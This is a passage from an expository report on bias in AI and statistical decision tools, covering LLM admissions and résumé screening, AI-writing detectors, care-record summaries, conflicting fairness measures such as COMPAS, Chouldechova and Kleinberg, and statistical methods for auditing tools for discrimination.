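The models favoured poorer applicants with equal academic records. Colleges grant fee waivers to low-income applicants. When the instructions left out the college's exact acceptance rate, qualifying for a waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.9 and 5.9, depending on the model. That would raise a 20% chance of admission to between 32% and 59%. Being the first in the family to attend college had a similar effect. In another version of the test, Gemma 2 considered applicants with the best records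 for the most selective colleges. It admitted 27% of those from the poorest fifth, more than four times its rate for the richest fifth.

Less direct signs of wealth had the opposite effect. Applicants from richer postcodes and private schools did slightly better than others with similar records. A poor applicant who never asked for a fee waiver could therefore miss the advantage of asking for one and still lose out slightly because of their postcode or school.

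Many American colleges deliberately give credit for hardship, so favouring poorer applicants isn't necessarily a fault. But a college using one of these models wouldn't have chosen the size of the preference, which would depend on the model and the wording of the instructions. When Nghiem and colleagues asked for a short explanation with each decision, the advantage for poorer applicants generally shrank but didn't disappear. Llama 3.1, which had rejected almost everyone, began admitting applicants at normal rates.

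Models that give advice have shown the opposite tendency. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models as school counsellors. The models recommended less ambitious college plans for low-income students than for affluent ones, particularly when they had little other information about the student. The two findings are compatible because a model may treat poverty both as a reason to give extra credit for good grades and as a sign of where a student is likely to end up.

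The four models that Nghiem and colleagues tested date from 2024 and are much smaller than today's best. The closest test of current models covers hiring, lending and medical triage instead of admissions. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications that differed only in the applicant's name, using names typical of different ethnic groups and of men and women. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names scored about 0.05 points higher than those with White names on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the models ranked four candidates side by side, the one listed first gained about 0.11 places, at least as much as any ethnic group did.

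That is good news about names, but it doesn't contradict the essay studies, because an essay contains hundreds of clues to someone's background and a name is only one short, fairly weak clue. Virginia Tech can delete the name from an answer but has to keep the phrasing.

### Software that looks for AI writing

Universities also use software to guess whether a language model wrote an essay. In the ETS survey, admissions staff rated this among the more ethical uses of AI, with an average of 3.29 out of 4. Gooch and Haviland warn that such software is more likely to misclassify the work of non-native speakers.

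Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the text's perplexity summarises these probabilities:

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first word, and *n* is the number of words. The perplexity would be 10 if every word had a probability of 1 in 10, and 40 if every word had a probability of 1 in 40. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a detector may treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. But someone with a limited English vocabulary also tends to choose common words.

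*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven popular detectors wrongly labelled more than half of a set of TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. People who had cheated could easily escape detection. When ChatGPT rewrote its own admission essays in more literary language, the detection rate fell from as high as 100% to at most 13%.

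Detector companies dispute how far this result still applies. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells software for detecting plagiarism and AI writing, replied that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. Even if the company's own finding is right, many application answers are shorter, including those at Virginia Tech, which have a 120-word limit.

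A much larger test gives a mixed answer. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service. To measure false positives, they looked at manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, largely before ChatGPT appeared, so any AI label was almost certainly wrong. They ran 13 public detectors on each manuscript before and after a native speaker had edited it. These are six of the results:

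| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The detectors at the top of the table are useless for this kind of writing. A program that flags everything isn't necessarily biased against non-native speakers, since it might flag native speakers just as often, and Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. The detectors at the bottom show that a high false positive rate for non-native writers isn't inevitable. But a detector could score 0% here by never flagging anything, so a university would also need to know how much AI writing it catches.

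The effect of editing is the clearest evidence that detectors respond to style. Each pair of documents had the same author and content, yet MAGE flagged fewer than half as many manuscripts after editing, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged more. Whether paying an editor protects an honest writer depends on which detector the university uses. The study left out commercial products, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

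Autistic writers may be at risk as well as non-native speakers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' work for AI. It also explains that such mistakes are hard to challenge because an AI detector gives only a verdict and a probability, whereas a plagiarism checker can identify the source that a student copied. Even a detector that rarely flags human writing, such as BiScope, could do a lot of harm in admissions. If it wrongly flagged 0.6% of applicants, a university with Virginia Tech's 57,622 applications would suspect about 350 honest people.

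Anderson (2026), in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, draws on experience teaching essay writing to low-income students who would be the first in their families to attend college. The Common App, an application form that many American colleges share, treats AI-generated content as fraud, while some colleges encourage applicants to use AI to support their own ideas. Colleges don't usually disclose how they detect AI writing, so applicants rarely know how their essays will be checked. Anderson's students try to learn what AI prose sounds like so that they can avoid it, often without help from their schools. This is one teacher's account, but it suggests that honest applicants may change how they write for fear of being flagged, a harm that false positive rates don't measure.

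### Summaries of care records

A language model can also affect a decision without giving a score. Stony Brook University in New York is testing tools that summarise applicants' essays and letters of recommendation, according to Gecker. Social workers can use similar tools to condense long case notes. If a summary leaves something out, the reader may never learn it was in the file.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025), of the London School of Economics, tested whether language models summarise care records differently for men and women. Rickman took real care records of 617 older people from a London council, made a male and a female version of each by swapping the words that show a person's sex, and had the models summarise both. The two versions described the same illnesses and needs, so a consistent difference between the summaries had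 to come from the model's treatment of men and women.

The results depended on the model. Summaries by an earlier generation of Google's Gemma than the one Gayed tested emphasized men's physical and mental health problems more, described them more directly, and more often played down women's needs. In one pair, the summaries described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women.

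Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary makes her sound more capable could receive less help than a man with the same record. The study didn't test whether this happens, because no social worker made decisions from the summaries. A council can avoid this bias by choosing a different model, as the result for Llama 3 shows, but it first has to compare models on records like its own. Comparing scores by group wouldn't reveal the problem, because summaries have no scores.

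## Why measures of fairness conflict

An institution can compare a tool's scores or decisions across groups in several ways, and the results often conflict. The imagined university's tool has almost the same positive predictive value for groups A and B, but its error rates favour A, so a critic and a defender of the tool could both cite correct figures.

### Three standards

| Standard | What has to be the same in each group | The university's tool (A and B) |
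|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of all applicants who are selected | 64% and 45% |
| Equal error rates | The false negative rate and the false positive rate | 10% and 25%; 25% and 15% |
| Equal predictive value | The share of selected applicants who would graduate | 84% and 83% |

Researchers also call these standards statistical parity, error rate balance and predictive parity. The university's tool nearly meets predictive parity but clearly fails the other two.

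The modern argument over these standards began in the American courts with COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. A positive prediction here means that the defendant is expected to reoffend, so a false positive harms the defendant. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

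Northpointe replied that a higher score meant much the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score were rearrested. ProPublica's standard was equal error rates, while Northpointe's was equal predictive value.

### Chouldechova's identity

The two findings are connected, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short formula. It follows from the four possible results of a yes-or-no prediction:

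| | Predicted no | Predicted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does not have the outcome | True negative | False positive |
| Has the outcome | False negative | True positive |

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them have the outcome. The tool misses a share of these equal to the false negative rate (FNR) and finds the rest:

true positives = *pN* × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value (PPV) gives the number of false positives that come with them. If the PPV is 80%, every 80 true positives come with 20 false ones, or a quarter as many. In general:

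false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome. *N* cancels, which leaves:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the university's group A, this gives 0.6/0.4 × 80/432 × 0.9 = 0.25, the same 25% as in the table.

The first factor, *p*/(1 − *p*), is the odds that a member of the group has the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the other two factors are identical, so their false positive rates must be proportional to their odds. The odds of graduating are 1.5 in group A and 1 in group B. If the university improved its tool until B had the same PPV and FNR as A, B's false positive rate would be A's 25% divided by 1.5, or about 17%. Applicants who would graduate would have the same chance of a place in both groups, but those who would drop out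 would still be more likely to get a place if they came from A.

In Broward County, the base rates of rearrest were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova describes three options: accept unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates or unequal positive predictive values (PPVs). Under the first option, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%, to lower their false positive rate to the white level while keeping PPVs equal. Chouldechova thinks that letting PPVs differ may be the best choice in some cases. An institution can do that by setting a different cut-off for each group, although in the United States this risks a claim of disparate treatment.

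The formula allows an imperfect tool to meet both standards in one case, when it selects only people who are certain to graduate. Such a tool would have a PPV of 100% and no false positives in either group, and it could miss the same share of graduates in both. But few applicants are certain to graduate, so it would leave most places empty.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. They ask for three things:

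1. Scores are calibrated within each group. Of the people in a group who score 0.7, 70% have the outcome.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

In the proof, *x* is the average score of future dropouts and *y* is the average score of future graduates. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. In group A, where 60% would graduate, 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.6. In group B, where 50% would graduate, 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5. The second and third conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Every graduate would have to score 1 and every dropout 0, which is perfect prediction.

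The other exception is equal base rates. If 60% of each group would graduate, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone a score of 0.6, which meets all three conditions but is useless for choosing between applicants. A tool can therefore meet the conditions when base rates are equal, but it may still fail them.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can't even approximately meet all three conditions unless its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to an admissions committee that estimates each applicant's chances by hand.

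Equal selection rates also conflict with the other standards. Calibrated scores average 0.6 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If error rates are equal, a tool that is better than chance will select a larger share of the group with the higher base rate.

### Predicting who will earn a degree

Gándara and colleagues report the error rates needed to apply the formula to real students. They started with a national survey of 15,244 people who were in 10th grade in 2002 and kept those who went to a four-year college. Their models used 27 inputs to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. They trained each model on 80% of the records, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

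In the test results for one type of model, a random forest, the error rates differed by race. Among students who earned a degree, the model wrongly predicted that 12% of White students and 19% of Black students wouldn't (the false negative rate). Among students who didn't earn a degree, it wrongly predicted that 65% of White students and 33% of Black students would (the false positive rate). The base rates, meaning the shares of students who earned a degree, were 72% for White students and 56% for Black students.

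The study doesn't give predictive values, so the counts and percentages in this table are calculated from its base rates and error rates, for 1,000 students in each group. The last column shows what would happen if Black students had the same PPV and FNR as White students.

| | White | Black | Black, with White PPV and FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree | 718 | 559 | 559 |
| of these, predicted to | 632 | 452 | 492 |
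| Did not earn a degree | 282 | 441 | 441 |
| of these, predicted to | 184 | 146 | 143 |
| Positive predictive value | 77% | 76% | 77% |
| False negative rate | 12% | 19% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 65% | 33% | 32% |

The predictive values are already almost equal for Black and White students. Lowering the false negative rate for Black students to the rate for White students would prevent wrong predictions for 40 future graduates per 1,000. But the gap in false positive rates would remain, at about 65% for White students and 32% for Black students, because White students' odds of earning a degree are twice as high.

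A better model would narrow that gap. If the PPV were 90% in both groups and the false negative rate 12%, the false positive rates would be about 25% and 12%. One rate would still be about twice the other, but far fewer students would get a wrong prediction.

The conflict between standards doesn't justify every disparity, as the results for Hispanic students show. Their base rate was 63%, their false negative rate 21% and their false positive rate 28%, which gives a PPV of about 83%. If their PPV and false negative rate had matched those of White students, their false positive rate would have been about 44%. The model was therefore stricter in predicting success for Hispanic students than for White ones. A lower cut-off for Hispanic students would have brought all three measures closer to the White figures. For Black students, a lower cut-off would narrow the gaps in error rates but move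 the PPV further below the White figure.

These calculations are approximate. The error rates imply that the model predicted success for about 82% of White students, but Gándara and colleagues report 84%, so the published figures don't quite match. Their main results also exclude students with missing information, and they don't say how many students remained. This could matter if students with incomplete records were less likely to graduate. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method used to fill in missing values affects how fair such predictions are.

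The data are also old, since these students finished high school around 2004. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *An Update on the Racial Gap in Six-Year College Completion Rates* (2025) reports that 69.0% of White and 44.0% of Black students who started college in autumn 2019 completed within six years. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, which collected the newer ones, also counts certificates and two-year degrees. But a gap that wide would make the conflict worse. With the PPV and FNR in the table's last column, the false positive rates would be about 57% and 20%.

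### The same mistake in admissions and in student support

Whether an error hurts a student depends on how the university uses the prediction. If it admits students who are predicted to succeed, an applicant wrongly predicted to fail is rejected. If it offers tutoring to students who are predicted to fail, the same error gives a student help they didn't need, while a wrong prediction of success leaves a struggling student without help.

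| Use of the prediction | Who loses out | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Future graduates who are refused a place | 12% | 19% |
| Student support | Students who won't finish and are offered no help | 65% | 33% |

The model would disadvantage Black students if used for admissions and White students if used to allocate support. The admissions case is hypothetical, because everyone in the data had already gone to college. According to Brookings, the inputs also included first-year college grades, which applicants do not yet have.

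Extra help can also harm students. Gándara and colleagues warn that staff may come to see minority students as likely to fail. If advisers then steer those students towards easier subjects, as faculty members said Navigate encouraged them to do, the help becomes more like a rejection.

### Two models at Virginia's community colleges

The table suggests that Black students would get more than their share of support. In *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about two models they built with data from Virginia's community colleges. They found that if colleges used either model to decide whom to help, too few Black students near the cut-off would receive support.

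The detailed figures come from a working paper by Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), and some of them changed before publication. The first model predicts whether a student will pass a course with at least a C, and the second predicts whether a student will earn a degree or certificate within six years. Neither model used race. White students had higher base rates for both outcomes, 79.8% against 69.4% for courses and 39.2% against 22.4% for degrees.

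The course model overestimated Black students' chances of passing. At nearly every score, they passed less often than White students with the same score. If colleges had offered help to everyone in the bottom 30% of scores, 53.8% of the White students offered help would have passed without it, compared with 47.2% of the Black students. Some Black students just above the cut-off would not have been offered help, although they were at greater risk of failing than some White students below it.

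To measure this, Bird and colleagues ran a simulation. They started with a list of the students below a cut-off. They then added the lowest-scoring Black student not yet on the list, removed the highest-scoring White student on it, and repeated this until both groups on the list had the same success rate. With a cut-off at the bottom tenth of course scores, the final list had 23.3% more Black students and 14% fewer White students than the starting list. The share of all Black students who were on the list rose from 14.1% to 17.3%.

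The error rates suggest the opposite, as they do in Gándara and colleagues' data. The course model correctly predicted failure for 52.4% of the White students who didn't pass, and the share was about 15% higher for Black students. More Black students have low scores, so a cut-off flags more of them, including many who are far below it. The higher share therefore doesn't mean that Black students already get priority for help. It also doesn't show whether the model ranks a Black and a White student near the cut-off in the right order, and that order decides who gets the last places in a tutoring scheme.

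The simulation also has a weakness, because it equalises the groups' average risks rather than their risks at the cut-off. Suppose a model's scores are perfectly calibrated probabilities of success, and colleges help everyone who scores below 0.5. Of 100 White students who qualify for help, 80 score 0.4 and 20 score 0.2, so 36 will succeed. Of 100 Black students who qualify, 50 score 0.4 and 50 score 0.2, so 30 will succeed. To equalise these rates, the simulation would add Black students who score above 0.5 and remove White students who score 0.4, even though the model has treated everyone correctly.

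This matters little for the course model, because students with the same score had clearly different results. It matters more for the degree model, whose low and middle scores were better calibrated. In the bottom 30%, 4.1% of White and 3.4% of Black students earned a degree, and that small difference may be partly because more of the Black students had very low scores. The evidence that Black students would lose support is therefore stronger for the course model.

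The size of the bias also depended on how many students a college planned to help. In the published version, the degree model's bias was more than five times as large when the cut-off was the bottom tenth as when it was the bottom half. The course model's bias was larger at the bottom half. The degree model could favour Black students if colleges used it to award honours places, because it overestimated their chances at the top of the scale too.

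Bird and colleagues found that training on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students didn't remove the bias. Adding race as an input reduced the bias in the course model but slightly increased it in the degree model. The bias was more than twice as large for first-term students, who have no college grades for a model to use, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term. This suggests that missing information is part of the problem.

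### The case for each standard

Equal selection rates are the easiest standard to check, because an institution doesn't need data on outcomes. A university knows whom it selected, but it can't calculate its false negative rate without knowing how rejected applicants would have done. The standard also makes sense when the recorded outcomes are too biased to trust, or when a benefit ought to reach every group equally. Chouldechova considers it well suited to jobs and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of crime. Its main weakness is that it doesn't account for what people would go on to do.

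The argument for equal error rates is that people who would behave in the same way deserve the same treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues write that people in the higher-scoring group who don't have the outcome have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova shows how a gap in error rates can lead to harsher penalties. If a high-risk label added ten months to a sentence, the gap of 21 percentage points in Broward County would mean that Black defendants who don't reoffend get sentences about two months longer on average than white defendants who don't reoffend. However, an institution can equalise error rates by making more mistakes about the group it used to judge well, which helps nobody. It may also have to let the same prediction mean different things in different groups.

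Equal predictive value, and calibration more generally, keeps a score's meaning the same across groups. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of graduating in one group and 50% in another, admissions officers who noticed would have a reason to discount it for the second group. An institution can check predictive value using only the people it selected, so equal predictive value is often the only outcome-based standard it can test. But a tool can meet this standard while rejecting many good candidates from one group, as the university's tool does.

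A university choosing whom to admit should give the most weight to the false negative rate, which measures how often it rejects qualified applicants. For a college with 100 tutoring places, calibration near the cut-off matters more. A welfare office that sends investigators to people's homes should care most about how many honest claimants they visit. The mathematics doesn't determine which measure to choose, and an institution should expect objections from the people its choice disadvantages.

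### When the base rates are in doubt

The recorded base rate, *p* in the formula, may be wrong. Chouldechova raises this problem for COMPAS, whose designers wanted to predict offences but could only observe arrests. In 2015, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people who reoffended would have counted as false positives or true negatives. If police catch offenders from one group more often, comparing the groups' error rates can mislead.

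A welfare office can have the same problem. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom misuse benefits. In each district, a tool flags 60 of those 100, along with 90 honest claimants. The tool treats the districts identically, but staff later discover 80% of the misuse in North but only 20% of the misuse in South.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 8% | 2% |
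| Flagged claimants | 150 | 150 |
| of these, misuse later recorded | 48 | 12 |
| Recorded predictive value | 32% | 8% |
| Recorded false negative rate | 40% | 40% |

The tool's true predictive value is 40% in both districts, but when calculated from the records it appears four times as high in North as in the other district. The false negative rate calculated from the records is correct, because staff overlook misuse equally often among flagged and unflagged claimants. If they checked flagged claimants more closely, that rate would be wrong too.

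*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its two-year COMPAS data, which raised the recorded rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changed the predictive values substantially but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

An accurate base rate can also reflect injustice. Gándara and colleagues attribute lower graduation rates among Black and Hispanic students partly to underfunded and segregated schools, and to families' having had fewer chances to build wealth. A calibrated model's scores reflect those disadvantages, and a university that rejects applicants because of those scores disadvantages them again. But a university that ignored the difference in graduation rates could admit students who need more support and then fail to provide it.

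Better support can reduce the conflict itself, unlike a change of cut-off. If grants and tutoring raised group B's graduation rate from 50% to 60%, both groups would graduate at the same rate, and the university could aim for equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal predictive value with a single tool.

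## Auditing a tool for discrimination

Auditors rarely have figures as complete as those in the imagined university's table. They usually start with a file of scores and decisions, often without anyone's race and with no results for the people the tool rejected. They have to decide what counts as selection, work out who belongs to which group and judge whether a gap could be due to chance. Any of these steps can turn a fail under the four-fifths rule into a pass.

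### Defining the decision and the groups

Suppose a tool marks applicants green, yellow or red:

| | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 applicants) | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Group B (100 applicants) | 20 | 45 | 35 |

If green and yellow both count as selection, the rates are 70% and 65% and the impact ratio is 0.93. If recruiters only have time to open the green files, the rates are 40% and 20% and the ratio is 0.50. An auditor can't tell from the scores alone which calculation is right, so they have to find out what recruiters do with the colours.

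Most audits compare selection rates between groups, although equal selection rates can conflict with other standards of fairness. The law usually determines which groups are compared, but an audit limited to sex and race can't detect whether a tool turns away disabled people. Examining one characteristic at a time can also hide disparities. In the Louisville proctoring data, women with darker skin had the worst results on most measures, and separate figures for sex and skin tone would have understated how much worse their results were.

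### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest way to find out which demographic group each applicant belongs to is to ask, but some employers don't, and many applicants don't answer. A public body may be able to get help from a statistics office, as DUO's auditors did. Otherwise, an auditor can estimate each person's group from clues such as surname and postcode.

Estimating people's group membership tends to hide disparities. Suppose a tool selects 60% of 800 applicants from group A and 45% of 200 from group B, a ratio of 0.75. The auditor guesses everyone's group and gets 90% of each group right. The 260 people labelled B then include 180 members of B and 80 members of A. The tool selected 129 of these 260 people, or 49.6%, and 441 of the 740 labelled A, or 59.6%. The ratio now appears to be 0.83, so the tool passes the audit.

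Wrong guesses about people's groups mix the groups, which normally brings their measured rates closer. But wrong guesses can exaggerate a gap if the tool treats the misclassified people differently from the rest of their group. For example, members of group B with surnames typical of group A may do better than the rest of B, and the auditor would count their successes toward A's rate.

An auditor who drops everyone whose group is unknown avoids guessing but assumes that these people fared like the others. Applicants who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the question about their group blank. The auditor can at least compare the overall selection rates of people who answered and people who didn't. A large difference would be a warning, though similar rates wouldn't prove that dropping these people is harmless.

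### Comparing the file with the people who could have applied

A selection rate is calculated only from the people in the data. If women are half of those qualified for a job but a fifth of the applicants, a tool that selects 30% of each sex will have a selection-rate ratio of 1.0, but four in five of the people it selects will be men. The auditor therefore needs an outside count of eligible people, such as census figures for the occupation. At Barcelona Activa, a comparison with the city's labour force showed that candidates aged 55 or over were missing from the data.

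An audit can also miss people who apply but never get a score. Suppose 100 blind applicants start an online test, and 60 give up because it doesn't work with their screen readers. The tool selects 24 of the 40 who finish, or 60%. All the sighted applicants finish, and the tool selects 60% of them too. The ratio of blind applicants' selection rate to sighted applicants' is 1.0 if the audit counts only finishers, but 0.4 (24% divided by 60%) if it counts everyone who started.

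This comparison shows who is missing, but the cause may be the advert, the test, an earlier filter or the applicants' preferences. The auditor needs other evidence to tell these causes apart.

### Could the gap be luck?

The impact ratio takes no account of how many people the tool assessed. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 people in one group and 12 of 30 in another. The ratio is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, far below 0.8, but the lower rate comes from only 30 people. The two-sample z-test divides the gap by the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance:

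z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and p is the share selected in both groups together. In the example, p is 72/130, or 0.554:

z = (0.60 − 0.40) / √(0.554 × 0.446 × (1/100 + 1/30)) = 0.20/0.1035 = 1.93

If the tool's choices had nothing to do with group membership, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in about one in 20 samples. Auditors conventionally treat a z of at least 1.96 as statistically significant, so this result just falls short. If the tool selected 600 of 1,000 and 120 of 300, the selection rates and their ratio would be the same, but z would be 6.1, which chance would almost never produce. For the imagined university's tool, which selected 512 of 800 and 90 of 200, z is 4.9.

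A z of 1.93 doesn't clear the tool. If it had rejected one more person from the smaller group, z would have been 2.25. With so few people, the sensible conclusion is that the auditor needs more data. (The formula is also only approximate for small groups, where an exact method such as Fisher's test is safer.)

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a tool selects 60,000 of 100,000 people in one group and 59,000 of 100,000 in another, z is 4.6 but the ratio is 0.98, so the gap is real but small. Many auditors therefore look for both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. Neither number shows why the gap exists or whether the employer can justify it.

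### Testing many jobs at once

An auditor who tests 100 jobs at a fair employer should expect about five significant gaps by chance. Auditors correct for this using p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It ranks the tests from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each one a limit of 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests. The auditor finds the last test in the list that is within its limit, and flags that test and every one above it. Here are the six smallest p-values from an invented audit of ten jobs:

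| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |

The other four p-values are above 0.2. Without correction, the auditor would flag six jobs. The Bonferroni correction would leave two of them flagged, and Benjamini–Hochberg would leave four. Benjamini–Hochberg aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the flagged jobs, on average.

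Correcting for multiple tests can miss real cases. An employer with only the fifth job would have run one test, with a p-value of 0.030, and found a significant gap. A regulator deciding where to look more closely may reasonably prefer the uncorrected list, but a researcher estimating how common the problem is should correct it.

### Splitting the average

Breaking down a tool's results can reveal disparities that cancel out in the total. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 70% of Black and 50% of white applicants for the warehouse, and the reverse for finance. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, both groups average 60%. The ratio of the lower recommendation rate to the higher is then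 1.0 overall but 0.71 within each job.

Overall acceptance rates can also show a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a tool accepts 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of group. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B apply for the easier job, and the rest apply for the other, the overall rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47. The tool accepts both groups at the same rate within each job, so the auditor should then ask why the groups apply for different jobs.

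Each time an auditor splits the results, fewer people are left in each group. Dividing them by job, year, sex and ethnicity may produce hundreds of groups too small to show whether the tool discriminates.

### Changing one fact in an application

An altered-application test checks whether a tool reacts to group membership itself by changing one fact in an application and keeping everything else the same. An auditor can't tell this from selection rates, because real groups also differ in experience, schooling and much else. Economists have long tested employers this way, sending out matched fictitious résumés with different names. Testing software is quicker, because an auditor can score both versions of an application in seconds.

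Suppose an auditor submits 100 applications twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The tool selects 60 of the A versions and 51 of the B versions. Twelve applications are selected only under the A name, and three only under the B name. If names didn't matter, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level under this comparison, called McNemar's test. It would not be significant under a z-test that treated the applications as coming from 200 unrelated people, which gives a z-score of only 1.3, below the required 1.96.

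Results for language models are mixed. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They changed the names to suggest different races and ethnic groups, and used Indian surnames associated with particular castes. They found little or no bias in any of the models. Earlier tests that they cite found lower scores for Black men's names and higher scores for women's. The models and instructions differ between studies, so a finding of little or no bias applies only to the version and set-up tested. Roy and colleagues also found that when a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it chose. An auditor who always put the same group first could mistake that effect for bias.

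Language models can also write the test applications, which makes repeated audits much cheaper. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, built a process for this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Their models first write a résumé with no clues to identity, then add one signal of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. Adding the signal in a separate step is meant to stop the writing model from also changing the person's apparent qualifications.

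The demonstration used 100 basic résumés and five jobs. The signals barely changed candidates' scores or who made the shortlist, but there were borderline results for how far candidates moved in the ranking and for the ranking's quality. One borderline result came from the neutral baseline, which had no signal added. Without that baseline, an auditor might have mistaken such variation for discrimination.

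Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies counterfactual testing to real records. The method replaces each person's group membership, and close proxies for it, with the advantaged group's values, then runs the tool again. If an applicant's score rises from 46 to 53 and the cut-off is 50, the original inputs lowered the score by 7 points and kept the applicant below the cut-off.

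Barach tested this method on census income records, treating an income above $50,000 as if it were a favourable hiring decision. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would have found 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% for a review that chose people by group alone. This comparison favours the method, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose result changes when the method replaces the inputs the auditor has listed. The method can't detect harm from a proxy that the auditor hasn't listed.

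That limitation applies to altered-application tests in general. An auditor who changes only the name won't detect the effect of postcodes, school records or writing style. Some tools don't take a name as input, so auditors can't test them by changing it.

### The pymetrics study

The company pymetrics screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, obtained under an agreement that gave pymetrics no power to edit or block the research. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. This was the first independent study to follow one vendor's decisions across many employers.

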